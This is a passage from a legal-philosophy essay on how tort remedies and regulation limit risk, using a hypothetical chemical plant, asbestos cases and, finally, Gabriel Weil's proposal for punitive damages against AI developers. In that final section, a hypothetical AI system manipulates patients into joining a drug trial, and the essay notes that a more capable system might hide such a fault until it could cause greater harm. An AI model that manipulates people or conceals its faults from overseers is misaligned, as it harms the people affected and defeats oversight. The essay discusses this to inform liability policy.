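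The calculation also needs a price for a death, and Geistfeld's argument implies that a regulator who sets that price may already have taken a position on the neighbours' rights.

### Choosing a remedy to reach the limit

For Calabresi and Melamed, the remedy is part of what the neighbours are entitled to. On the cost-benefit view, officials first set the limit and then choose a remedy to reach it. Once they have decided that the wall is needed, they can order the company to build it, fine the company for leaving it out, or rely on the threat of damages. Giving every neighbour a veto would be a poor choice, since one of them might block a plant that easily passes the cost-benefit test.

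In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked whether making people pay for the harm they cause would do more to get them to take worthwhile precautions than making them follow safety rules beforehand.

The choice between damages and regulation depends first on who knows more about the danger. A company usually understands its valves better than an official does, and a single rule for every chemical plant will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Damages let each company use what it knows. But a company has little reason to pay for a twenty-year study of a slow-acting poison if its competitors can use the results for free, so a public agency may be better placed to learn about that kind of danger.

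Damages also deter only companies that can pay them and expect to be sued. A company with few assets has little more to lose from killing a thousand people than from killing ten. A company whose chemicals cause cancer decades later may never be sued, because the victims can't prove that its chemicals made them ill or because it has closed. In both cases the threat of damages is too weak, and safety rules can make up for it.

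Finally, liability and regulation differ in what they cost to run. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas inspectors have to visit safe plants as well as dangerous ones. Shavell concluded that knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation. For many activities, a combination works better than either alone.

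The chemical plant needs regulation whether the danger is an explosion or routine leaks. The cause of an explosion would be obvious, but the damages could bankrupt the company. Leaks would kill people one at a time, so the company could afford each claim, but few families could prove that a leak caused the death.

*Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* agrees that regulation must make up for what tort law can't do, but disagrees about how much precaution regulation should require. Where an injury is irreparable, American federal rules often require more precaution than costs and benefits would justify. If those rules rest on a coherent principle, Fried's critics may have an alternative to cost-benefit analysis after all.

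### Risks that people impose on each other

An earlier alternative, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972), contrasts two ways of deciding tort cases. Under one of them, the "paradigm of reasonableness", a court weighs the costs of the risk against its benefits, and a victim recovers nothing if the risk was worth running. A chemical company that had built its second wall would therefore owe nothing to the family of a neighbour who died anyway.

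Under Fletcher's preferred "paradigm of reciprocity", the usefulness of the risk is irrelevant. A victim may recover if the defendant exposed her to a risk greater in degree, and different in kind, from the risks she imposed on him. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot is liable for a collision only if he was careless. People on the ground pose no danger to planes overhead, so if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner must pay even if the pilot flew carefully.

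Fletcher uses this idea to bring together cases that judges had explained in different ways. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, water from a new reservoir broke through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. Both defendants had to pay, although the reservoir was lawful and leaving the dock would have been foolhardy. Fletcher thinks both cases would have come out differently if the risks had run both ways, for example if the reservoir had stood in a textile district full of dams and mills, or if two ships had tied up to the same buoy. Where people endanger each other equally, making them pay for all the harm they do only replaces the risk of being hurt with the risk of being sued.

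Reciprocity allows for excuses. Even if the defendant imposed a risk that the victim did not impose in return, a court should ask whether it is fair to single out the defendant, who may have had no way of knowing about the danger.

Fletcher's test lets a court set a limit without adding up gains and losses, because the court needs to compare only the risks that the company and its neighbours impose on each other. The neighbours keep no vats of poison, so the company owes compensation for every death, with or without the wall, and whether it makes medicines or fireworks.

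But the line determines who must pay, which is Fried's second question. Fletcher himself says that the risk in strict liability cases is generally reasonable and "legally immune to injunction", so the plane may fly and the company may run its plant.

He comes closer to a limit on conduct when he describes a negligent risk as one that unduly exceeds the level people in the same activity accept from each other. By that test, a drunk driver among sober ones would be negligent. The test is less useful when the shared level is itself too high. If every driver on a motorway went at 120 miles an hour, they would endanger each other equally and none would exceed the norm, so a legislature that wanted a lower speed limit would need another reason for it.

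### Reducing risk as far as is feasible

A rights-based limit on conduct has to allow some dangerous activities and still protect people who create no danger themselves. Christopher Schroeder's *Rights Against Risks* (1986), an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses how to regulate such risks. Steigleder cites it, along with work by Samuel Scheffler and Sven Ove Hansson, for the familiar point that an unqualified right against risk would restrict people's freedom too much. The rights-based view therefore depends on whether anyone can qualify the right without going back to adding up costs and benefits.

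Steigleder's qualification, which permits serious risks that belong to a practice protecting everyone's rights better, only partly succeeds. If the practice makes each person's rights more secure, nobody has to add up gains and losses across people. But a chemical plant may make a thousand neighbours less safe while its medicines protect a million patients. Deciding that rights are better protected overall would then require that addition, which Nozick disparagingly called a "utilitarianism of rights".

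Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, disputes Fried's claim by pointing to two other standards that already appear in American regulation. A safety standard requires a company to eliminate all significant risks of death or devastating injury. A feasibility standard requires the same unless eliminating the risk would cripple the activity. Keating bases both on the separateness of persons and on the idea that avoiding harm to people takes priority over benefiting them. Keating (2019) adds that critics wrongly assume safety must either come above everything or be traded against every other good.

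Feasibility leads to a different result from the negligence formula. The wall, the valves and the tanks would together cost the chemical company $170,000 a year, which it could easily pay out of a $1 million profit. If even a 1-in-400,000 risk of death counts as significant, the company must install all three, and the permitted risk falls to 1 in 800,000. This would be so whether it had ten neighbours or a thousand. A regulator can apply this rule without putting a monetary value on a death or counting how many people would gain from cheaper chemicals.

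That is a real limit, and it meets the test Fried set. She asked only for criteria that could distinguish some risky conduct from the rest in practice, and said she was not asking whether they would be better than cost-benefit analysis. So her claim that nobody has an alternative seems too strong.

The standard still needs a cut-off for "significant". The US Clean Air Act, for example, refers to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million for the person most exposed to a source of emissions. McCarthy's objection to cut-offs applies to any such figure. Adler (2003) goes further in *Risk, Death and Harm*. He argues that regulators' reliance on frequentist risk, meaning the rate at which a harm occurs in some group of people, "has no normative basis".

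The worry resembles Stephen Perry's doubt about the revolver. In an example Steigleder takes from Perry, a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work develop a severe lung disease, but whether each man is susceptible may already be settled. A regulator can still use the figure as the best available evidence that the workplace is dangerous.

The feasibility standard can also be expensive, and sometimes it causes more deaths. Fried mentions that Britain checked all its tracks for safety after a railway accident. The disruption led commuters to drive instead, and in all likelihood more of them died on the roads than the checks would save on the trains. A regulator who looks at one industry at a time will easily miss such effects. Keating's supporters could count the road deaths too, since these are also devastating injuries, but they would then be comparing the number of deaths on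 the roads with the number prevented on the trains.

Deciding which activities should continue is harder. Suppose the plant makes novelty fireworks, exposes each neighbour to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death every year, and could not become any safer without closing. The feasibility standard would let it stay open, because eliminating the risk would cripple it. The safety standard would close it, but would also close an equally dangerous plant that made the only treatment for a common and fatal disease.

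Most people would want to treat the two plants differently. Comparing individuals one by one would do that, since a customer's enjoyment of a firework is trivial beside a neighbour's life, while a patient's survival is not. But suppose the second plant's drug saves one patient a year and the plant kills one neighbour a year on average. If researchers then find a way for the plant to save ten thousand patients a year, the case for running it seems much stronger, although no single patient has more at stake than before. This makes it hard to reject Fried's conclusion that the numbers must count.

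## How each remedy changes the risk that is allowed

A regulator who weighs costs against benefits can set a single limit for the chemical plant. If no regulator has set one, the limit depends on what the people at risk can get from a court or from the company. An example with invented figures shows how much these limits can differ.

### One activity, five remedies

Suppose an activity would earn its owner $10 million but carries a probability *p* of an accident that would cost each of 1,000 neighbours $1 million, or $1 billion in all. The owner has $100 million to pay damages with. He knows *p* and goes ahead if and only if his expected profit is at least zero. The permitted risk is the highest *p* at which he goes ahead.

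If he needs the consent of every neighbour, he has to buy it. Each asks for her expected loss plus $5,000 to cover what the bargaining costs her, so together they ask for

1,000 × ($1,000,000 × *p* + $5,000) = $1 billion × *p* + $5 million.

He can pay that out of his $10 million only if *p* is 0.5 percent or less. The bargaining uses up half of the profit, so it halves the permitted risk.

Now suppose the law lets him go ahead without consent if he pays in advance for the exposure. He owes the neighbours their expected loss, $1 billion × *p*, so the law permits a risk of up to 1 percent. If he instead pays damages after an accident, and can pay them in full, his expected cost and the limit are the same. McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule and Natural Lottery Rule therefore allow the same amount of risk, as long as every victim collects.

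This owner, however, can't pay in full. He can lose at most $100 million, so his expected cost is only $100 million × *p*, and he will go ahead at any risk up to 10 percent. Finally, if nobody can claim damages but a court will stop the activity when an accident is more likely than not, the owner may go ahead at any risk up to 50 percent.

| Remedy | The owner goes ahead if | Permitted risk | Neighbours' expected loss at that risk |
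|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of every neighbour | $1 billion × *p* + $5 million ≤ $10 million | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Payment in advance for the exposure | $1 billion × *p* ≤ $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| Damages after harm, from an owner who can pay in full | $1 billion × *p* ≤ $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| Damages after harm, from this owner | $100 million × *p* ≤ $10 million | 10% | $100 million |
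| Injunction if harm is more likely than not, no damages | *p* ≤ 50% | 50% | $500 million |

A regulator who compared costs with benefits would choose 1 percent, where the expected loss equals the profit. An injunction is the most powerful order a court can make here, yet it allows the most risk, because nobody can get one until *p* passes 50 percent. Legal systems usually offer damages as well, so the owner has to respect whichever limit is lower and would stop at 10 percent.

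### Owners who cannot pay

The difference between 1 percent and 10 percent arises only because the owner is judgment-proof, meaning he cannot pay the damages he would owe. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, give such inability to pay as one reason the threat of damages often fails to prevent careless accidents.

If the accident would cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, an owner who could pay in full would accept at most a 0.5 percent chance of it. An owner who can lose no more than $100 million would still accept up to a 10 percent chance.

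He also has too little reason to take care. Suppose *p* is 4 percent and a $3 million safety device would cut it to 2 percent. The device would reduce the neighbours' expected loss by $20 million but save the owner only $2 million in expected damages, so he won't buy it.

Payment in advance avoids the problem by replacing a small chance of an enormous debt with a smaller sum that he can pay. At a risk of 4 percent, he would owe $40 million immediately. He has the money, but the activity isn't worth that much to him, so he gives it up or makes it safer. However, somebody must estimate *p* and collect the money before any accident, and the neighbours may still end up badly off. Each receives $10,000 for a 1 percent risk but loses $1 million if the accident happens. The payment limits the risk, but it covers the loss only if the neighbours pool the money or buy insurance.

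### Hold-outs, lawsuits and asking prices

The figure for consent is correct only if every neighbour asks a modest price. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the neighbours ask for $6 million altogether, which leaves the owner $4 million, and any neighbour who realises this can demand a large part of it for herself. If one of them insists on an extra $3 million, the permitted risk falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. If she insists on an extra $5 million, or refuses, the owner may not impose any risk. The other four figures stay the same, because under those remedies he doesn't need her agreement.

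The figures for damages assume that victims always sue and always win. If they succeed only one time in four, perhaps because they can't prove what caused their losses, the permitted risk rises to 4 percent for an owner who can pay in full and to 40 percent for this owner, who can pay only a tenth of the harm. If they succeed one time in ten, the figures are 10 percent and 100 percent. This owner would then go ahead even if he knew the accident would happen, since he would earn $10 million and expect to pay $10 million. Here, each of the two weaknesses that Shavell identified in damages raises the permitted risk tenfold, so together they raise it a hundredfold.

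People may also ask for much more than their expected loss as a danger grows. Suppose each neighbour wants twice her expected loss when *p* is 1 percent, three times when it is 2 percent, and in general 1 + 100*p* times. The owner can then obtain everyone's consent only if

$1 billion × *p* × (1 + 100*p*) + $5 million ≤ $10 million,

which puts the permitted risk at about 0.37 percent. If he pays in advance at the neighbours' own prices, without the bargaining costs, the limit is about 0.62 percent. It stays at 1 percent if a court sets the payment at the expected loss, and damages after an accident don't change either, because the court still awards $1 million to each victim. Geistfeld's point that the price of safety depends on who holds the entitlement therefore matters most for remedies that use the holder's own price.

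The model assumes that the owner knows *p*, which favors damages. A real owner may underestimate *p* and go ahead at a risk he would have refused had he known it. A cautious owner might instead stop too early to protect his $100 million.

### Injunctions against feared harm

Courts seldom name a probability of harm at which they will stop an activity, but they have long been reluctant to stop one that hasn't yet hurt anyone. English lawyers call an order against feared harm a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears".

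*The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, an essay hostile to the growth of liability, describes a classic example, *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885). A chemical manufacturer was piling waste beside a river, and the owner of a paper mill downstream asked a court to stop him. Nobody disputed that the waste would do damage if it got into the water, but it was unclear when or whether it would. Mr Justice Pearson refused the injunction. He said that a claimant who has not yet suffered damage must prove that the danger is imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, and he was inclined to add that it must be irreparable. Unless the danger is so close that nobody can doubt the outcome, the claimant must show that he will be unable to protect himself later.

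The mill owner could go back to court if the danger grew. The case for making him wait is that many apparent threats never cause harm, so a court that postpones a lawsuit often avoids it. But waiting works only where the claimant can see the harm coming. The mill owner could watch a heap of waste creep towards a river, whereas the neighbours of the chemical plant might get no warning before an explosion.

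Later English judges disagreed about how certain the harm must be. Under *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), a court could act at once on evidence that injury "will be done" if it does not intervene. The judgment also cited Lord Eldon's phrase "extreme probability of irreparable injury". In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), Lord Justice Russell denied that the probability of future injury was an absolute standard. He thought a court should aim at justice between the parties in all the circumstances, which lets it consider how serious the damage would be as well as how likely it is.

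The difference would be large in the model. If the court closes the activity, society loses $10 million. If it refuses the injunction, the neighbours bear an expected loss of $1 billion × *p*. A court that minimised the expected loss would grant the injunction whenever *p* exceeded 1 percent. Always requiring a probability above 50 percent would minimise the expected loss only if the accident cost $20 million, which is twice what the activity earns and one-fiftieth of the loss in the model. Under *Hooper*, a court can take the larger loss into account, although a judge who distrusts the estimate of *p* may still want evidence that the danger is close.

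Claimants can fail even under the more flexible test. Counsel's *Windsor Clive and others v Rees and another* summarises a dispute in which landowners sought a permanent injunction to stop a tenant and his son from interfering with the landowners' rights under several tenancy agreements. The court found that the landowners had met neither condition for an order against feared harm.

*The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* claims that judges in the United States now only pay lip service to imminence and would certainly grant the injunction that the mill owner wanted. Adar and Perry describe nearly the opposite. They say that an injunction against feared harm requires a high probability of harm, which is so hard to show that the case law contains no such injunctions in negligence claims. They found no American law review article about injunctions in negligence. Part of the disagreement arises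 because *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* also considers nuisance and judicial review of regulators. A neighbour who can describe a danger as a nuisance, or point to a statute, may have a much better chance of an injunction than one who can only say that the company is careless.

### Irreparable injury in *eBay v. MercExchange*

American claimants must usually also show that money would not be enough. The Supreme Court set out this requirement in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent on a kind of online market. The trial court refused an injunction, mainly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and didn't use it commercially. The appeals court reversed, following a general rule that courts should almost always issue injunctions against patent infringers.

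The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. A claimant who wants a permanent injunction must show that she has suffered an irreparable injury, that money cannot adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. A patent gives its owner a right to exclude others, but the Court held that "the creation of a right is distinct from the provision of remedies".

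Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, worried about hold-outs like the neighbour who demands an extra $3 million. He observed that some firms buy patents only to collect fees, and that if a patent covers one small component of a product, the threat of an injunction lets its owner demand far more than the component is worth. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three, thought courts had good reason to grant injunctions in most past patent cases, because damages let an infringer use an invention against the owner's wishes. Coleman and Kraus's classical liberal makes the same objection to liability rules.

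A neighbour of the chemical plant could easily meet parts of this test. No payment can make up for her death, and if the company is judgment-proof, she has a further argument that damages are inadequate. But she must also show that she "has suffered" an injury, which is harder for someone who fears an explosion than for a patent owner. Even if she does, she must still show that closing the plant would be fair to the company and would not harm the public. An injunction under this test is much weaker than the veto of a pure property rule, because a court can refuse it for the sort of reason that kept the cement works in *Boomer* open.

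### Reserve Mining

An instructive American case on feared harm involved the Reserve Mining Company, which two steel firms owned jointly. Its plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, processed 12 percent of the country's iron ore and dumped the waste into Lake Superior. The United States, Michigan, Wisconsin, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued to stop it. According to *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974), the case was mainly about water pollution until June 1973, when attention turned to asbestos-like fibres that the company was discharging into the air and water. On April 20, 1974, after 139 days of trial and more than 100 witnesses, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to close.

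In his memorandum in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), Judge Lord held that Reserve's discharge was clearly a serious hazard to health. He acknowledged that nobody could yet measure the hazard, because diseases from asbestos increase significantly only 15 to 20 years after first exposure and medical knowledge of the subject was at an early stage.

The Eighth Circuit let the plant keep running while it considered *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). Resources' *Toxic Waters*, a magazine article from the period, explains that it and the trial court differed only over immediate closure. The evidence was limited, nobody had linked the discharge to an actual case of cancer, and closing the plant would do great economic damage. The Eighth Circuit affirmed an injunction but changed its terms. It held that even a potential threat to public health could be grave enough to require the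 company to abate it. But the danger was neither imminent nor certain, as Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports, so the court told the company to move its dumping onshore instead of closing at once.

During the litigation, the company estimated that one onshore site would cost about $243 million, less than half of what it had previously claimed for an alternative to the lake. A court that weighs hardships often has to rely on such figures from the party with the most to lose.

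According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co*, the appeals court confirmed in October 1976 that the dumping must stop on July 7, 1977, more than three years after Judge Lord's order. It also upheld fines against the company, but only because the waste had discoloured the water in breach of a state permit. The trial court had reasoned that "reasonable medical concern" about the waste was itself a breach, but the appeals court disagreed. So the uncertain danger that justified an order to change the plant did not justify fining the company for past dumping, at least under the wording of that permit.

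A Duluth resident whose drinking water contained the fibres would almost certainly have lost a suit for damages for future cancer in 1975, because she wasn't ill. The injunction was available before damages were, which suggests that courts don't always demand more proof for the stronger remedy.

### A worker who was exposed but not ill

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) shows how hard it can be to get money for a risk alone. From 1985 to 1988, Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, spent about an hour of each working day removing insulation from pipes, often covering himself with dust that contained asbestos. One of his experts estimated that this had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his chance of dying from cancer or another asbestos-related disease, and another put the increase at 1 to 3 points, even after allowing for his years of smoking.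 By comparison, a neighbour of the chemical plant would have to live beside it for a thousand years to accumulate a risk of 1 percent.

The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley, who had no symptoms, sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for injuries caused by their employers' negligence. He sought damages for his fear of cancer and about $34,000 for medical checks ($950 a year for 36 years), but the Court refused both.

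The law allowed a worker to recover for fear if his employer's negligence had caused a "physical impact" on him or put him in immediate danger of physical harm. The Court held that contact with a substance that might cause disease many years later was not a "physical impact." It also noted that Buckley had little evidence of distress apart from his own testimony, had kept smoking, and had not taken the chance to move to other work. It asked how a jury could tell whether a strong reaction to a rise in the risk of death, say from 23 to 28 percent, was genuine and reasonable. Some 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, so the Court worried that such claims could cost a vast amount and that paying healthy people might leave less for those who later fell ill.

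California's highest court had already adopted a trigger very close to the model's. It allowed damages for fear of cancer in a negligence case only if the claimant was more likely than not to develop the disease. Buckley's risk was at most a tenth of that threshold.

The claim for medical checks was stronger, because a doctor's bill is easier to verify than fear. Several state courts had allowed such claims but had suggested or imposed limits, such as paying the money into a court-supervised fund. The Supreme Court rejected the ordinary lump sum that Buckley wanted. It noted that doctors might recommend some of the checks anyway, that tens of millions of people might qualify, and that federal regulations already required employers to monitor workers exposed to asbestos. It left open whether a more limited remedy was possible. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, would have let Buckley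 recover the cost of the checks.

A Justice Department brief lists rulings from Georgia, Texas and Alabama that extended the decision, relying on it to reject claims for fear of disease or for medical checks. *Two Recent Decisions Advance Post-Buckley Trend Rejecting Medical Monitoring* (Bryant, 2006) adds rulings by a federal court in Texas and a state court in New Jersey. The New Jersey court rejected a claim for medical checks even though the state's highest court had been among those that allowed such claims in the 1980s.

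### Adar and Perry's proposal

Adar and Perry think Buckley should not have needed an injury to sue. They would let people sue whenever someone exposes them to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, whether or not harm follows. They first argue that negligence law is contradictory. A driver owes each pedestrian a duty to take care and breaches that duty by driving carelessly, but the pedestrian has no claim until the driver hits her. By contrast, a person can sue for trespass or breach of contract without proving damage.

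Adar and Perry also argue that careless conduct is unfair to the person it endangers, because it treats her safety as less important than the careless person's convenience. Even if the main harm never happens, a risk often has other effects, such as frightening people, making them pay for precautions, lowering the value of their homes or keeping them away from places they would like to go. But Adar and Perry do not want to call the risk itself a harm. They say harm should be a condition for compensation, not for having a claim.

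Since there is no harm to compensate, the claim needs other remedies. Adar and Perry prefer injunctions, particularly when serious injury is possible and the company could take a simple and effective precaution. A court might also award one of four kinds of money:

- nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the wrong;
- punitive damages, if the conduct was outrageous;
- disgorgement, which makes the company hand over what it saved by leaving out precautions;
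- risk-based damages, roughly equal to the expected harm.

The injunction would make the most difference in the model. Under Learned Hand's test, any *p* above 1 percent would be unreasonable, since the owner can avoid the risk by giving up $10 million. The neighbours could then stop the activity at 1 percent instead of 50, even though the owner is judgment-proof, because an order to stop doesn't depend on what he can pay.

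The proposal would do less for Buckley himself. While he was still stripping pipes, a court could have ordered the railroad to protect him. By the time he sued, nothing could undo the exposure, so only the money remedies would have been left. Adar and Perry are most cautious about these remedies and warn against giving risk-based damages to everyone in a mass-exposure case.

### Objections to suing over risk

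The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib argues that only an injury singles out one person as the victim. Without an injury, a claimant is one of many people the company might have hurt. Adar and Perry reply that the duty of care already links the company to particular people. Their reply seems right for the plant's thousand neighbours, whom the company can list by name, but less clearly right for all the pedestrians a careless driver passes in an afternoon.

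Another critic, Heidi Hurd, claims that a risk is only an estimate of what might happen and so cannot be a wrongful act. Adar and Perry answer that courts assess dangers from objective evidence and that many legal wrongs involve no harm. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that people need some freedom to be careless when nobody gets hurt. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of care already balances freedom against safety, so nobody needs an additional freedom to fall below it. That is persuasive in principle, but it does not remove the practical burden on a driver who has no right to be careless but might reasonably dread a lawsuit for every lapse.

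The economic objection is that companies would pay twice. Let *P* be the probability of harm and *L* the loss. If people can sue for the exposure and again after an accident, the company expects to pay 2*PL*. If the court deducts the earlier payment from later damages, the company still expects to pay

*PL* + (1 − *P*)*PL* = *PL*(2 − *P*),

which is nearly double when *P* is small. Under strict liability, double payment would cut the permitted risk in the model from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. But Adar and Perry propose liability only for negligence, and a company that takes reasonable care would owe nothing under either rule. It therefore has no reason to take more than reasonable care, unless courts make mistakes. If a $150 precaution would prevent an expected loss of $100, a company should leave it out. If courts wrongly treated the omission as negligent and made the company pay twice, it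 would buy the precaution to avoid paying $200.

Adar and Perry would prevent double payment by letting each person sue only once, either for the exposure or for the harm. They admit this may seem harsh. A worker in Buckley's position who took risk-based damages for a 3 percent chance of death would get about 3 percent of the value of a full claim, and nothing more if he later developed cancer.

The number of claims is a bigger difficulty, as it was for McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* mocks lawsuits over exposure by imagining one against a nuclear power station. It multiplies a 1-in-10-million chance of an accident by $100 billion in damage to get an expected loss of $10,000, then divides this among 10,000 neighbours. Each would receive a dollar, less the lawyer's share. Paying for small risks one lawsuit at a time is wasteful, but the example is a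 weak objection to injunctions, since a single neighbour can obtain one that protects everybody.

Adar and Perry expect few people to sue, because most never learn of the risks they face and those who find out have little to gain from suing. This reduces the burden of their reform but also its benefit. If the neighbours don't know that the company left out a containment wall, their right to demand one will not make the plant safer.

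This is partly why Stewart (1986), in *The Role of the Courts in Risk Management*, would give the main responsibility to government agencies. An agency can act on behalf of many people who each face a risk too small to sue over. It can also compare one danger with another, whereas a court that blocks a new plant may unknowingly keep a more dangerous old one in business. But Stewart complained that the agencies of his time regulated trivial risks at great expense and ignored far more serious ones that would have been cheaper to reduce.

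### Do stronger remedies need stronger proof?

The English cases and *eBay* suggest that a stronger remedy protects people more once they have it but is harder to get. In the model, an injunction is the strictest remedy, but it becomes the weakest if it is available only when harm is probable. A veto for every neighbour limits the risk to at most 0.5 percent, while an injunction that requires probable harm allows a hundred times as much.

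The American asbestos cases don't fit this pattern. The plaintiffs in Reserve Mining won an injunction without proving that anyone was ill or probably would be, and Buckley could not get $950 a year from a railroad that admitted its negligence. Adar and Perry's proposal doesn't fit the pattern either, since it would set a higher standard of proof for people who want damages for exposure than for those who want an injunction.

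A better explanation is that courts require a stronger showing when a mistake would be expensive. Closing a harmless plant would be expensive, and so would letting tens of millions of healthy people sue, even if each received very little. In Reserve Mining, the appeals court accepted weak evidence of a grave danger and adjusted the remedy to it by giving the company time to move its waste. If the fears proved wrong, that order would cost less than an immediate shutdown.

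The choice is therefore less stark than in the model, because a court can order a precaution, set a deadline or require monitoring instead of either closing an activity or leaving it alone. It can reasonably do so on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. But people remain exposed in the meantime, as they did in Duluth while the company prepared to stop.

### One right or several?

On the view that grows out of Calabresi and Melamed's work, neighbours who can refuse a risk have a different entitlement from neighbours who can only claim damages. The model's limits range from 0.5 to 50 percent, but differences in the permitted risk don't by themselves show that the neighbours' rights differ. The table's two rows for damages apply the same legal rule, and the limit rises from 1 percent to 10 percent only because one owner is poorer. Having less money doesn't give a company the right to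 impose ten times the danger. The poorer company's neighbours have the same right as the others, but the law enforces it badly.

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Buckley* also fits this description. The majority accepted that Buckley had "suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer" and still refused to award him anything. Most of its reasons concerned the difficulty of sorting good claims from bad ones and the number of people who might bring them. If a cheap blood test could show which exposed workers would develop cancer, those reasons would be much weaker, and the Court might well allow the claims of workers who tested positive, although the railroad's duty to protect its workers would be unchanged. A regulation also already required employers to provide the medical checks that Buckley could not make his employer pay for in court, and anyone who inferred his rights from tort remedies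 alone would have missed that requirement.

Other refusals are harder to describe as imperfect enforcement. Under the test in *eBay*, a claimant can prove that her injury is irreparable and that money is inadequate, and still lose because an injunction would do too much harm to the defendant or the public. Better evidence of her injury would not help her, because the court has decided that other people's interests prevail over her wish to be free of the intrusion. Calabresi and Melamed would call this deciding who holds an entitlement. If the chemical plant stays open for that reason, its neighbours have a legal claim to payment but no legal right to refuse the danger. McCarthy could still say that the company infringes their moral right every day it operates.

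## Making AI developers pay: liability when nobody could collect

A claim to payment protects people only if somebody can pay and somebody is left to collect. Suppose a company trains an AI system that has a small chance of killing a million people. If it did, damages at $10 million a death, roughly the figure American regulators use, would come to $10 trillion, and the company would go bankrupt long before paying them. If the system killed everyone, no court would be left to order payment.

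Such a company is judgment-proof, like the owner in the earlier model, and even $100 billion would pay for only ten thousand deaths. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could feasibly compensate the victims.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Weil gives the example of a developer with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He calls this a good bet for the developer but a bad one for the world. If we count only people now alive and only the developer's profit, whether it is bad for the world depends on the dollar value we put on a life. The expected gain is $50 billion and the expected loss is 8,000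 deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $80 billion and the bet is a bad one, but at $1 million it is $8 billion and the bet is worth taking.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants to change American law in two ways. Someone injured by an AI system normally has to prove negligence by showing that the developer left out a well-established precaution. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. With AI, a court would ask whether the usual tests had been run, but probably not whether the developer should have released a system that nobody fully understood. Weil's first change would therefore be to apply strict liability, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

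Strict liability still covers only harm that somebody can sue over. Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after "warning shots", accidents that a court can deal with but that could easily have been far worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, it manipulates patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to do this. A system that better understood its situation might have hidden the same fault until it could do much more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for the patients' injuries and also for having risked a catastrophe.

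To see how large the extra award must be, suppose that on the day of its release a system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm that nobody could collect is

1/100,000 × $10 trillion = $100 million.

Suppose it also had a 10 percent chance of causing a related accident small enough to sue over. The developer pays only if that accident happens, so the punitive award must be

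$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion.

Before the release, the developer can then expect to pay $100 million for the catastrophe it might cause, as well as ordinary damages.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages in a particular case:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, *C*ₚ is the harm the claimant suffered, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If the accident in the illustration does $50 million of harm, *C*ₜ is 10 percent of that, or $5 million. The first ratio is therefore 10, and the award is again $1 billion. The last ratio adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe, so a claimant gets more if the precautions that would have protected her would also have made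 the catastrophe much less likely.

To calculate *C*ₜ, courts would have to estimate how likely the accident was as well as how much harm it did. Weil says *C*ₜ should be fairly easy to estimate because a court need only work out the compensable harm the system has actually done, but that leaves out the accident's probability. In the illustration the harm is $50 million, so using it as *C*ₜ would make the ratio 1 and the award only $100 million. Since the accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $10 million, a tenth of what the proposal requires.

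### Who decides how near it was?

A jury would normally set the award after hearing experts for both sides. Weil would have it decide how risky a reasonable developer, knowing what this one knew or should have known, would have thought this system was at release. The jury would not have to estimate the overall probability that AI will cause human extinction. The accident may suggest which dangers to investigate, but the jury should not treat it as something the developer could have foreseen. To estimate the risk, experts could test whether the system is capable of causing a particular catastrophe and, if so, how likely it would be to cause it.

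Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks the incentive still works if their awards are right on average. That holds only if the developer can pay whatever a jury awards. Suppose the correct award is $1 billion, and that half of juries would award $100 million and the other half $1.9 billion. The average is correct, but a developer with $1.2 billion expects to pay only $650 million, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

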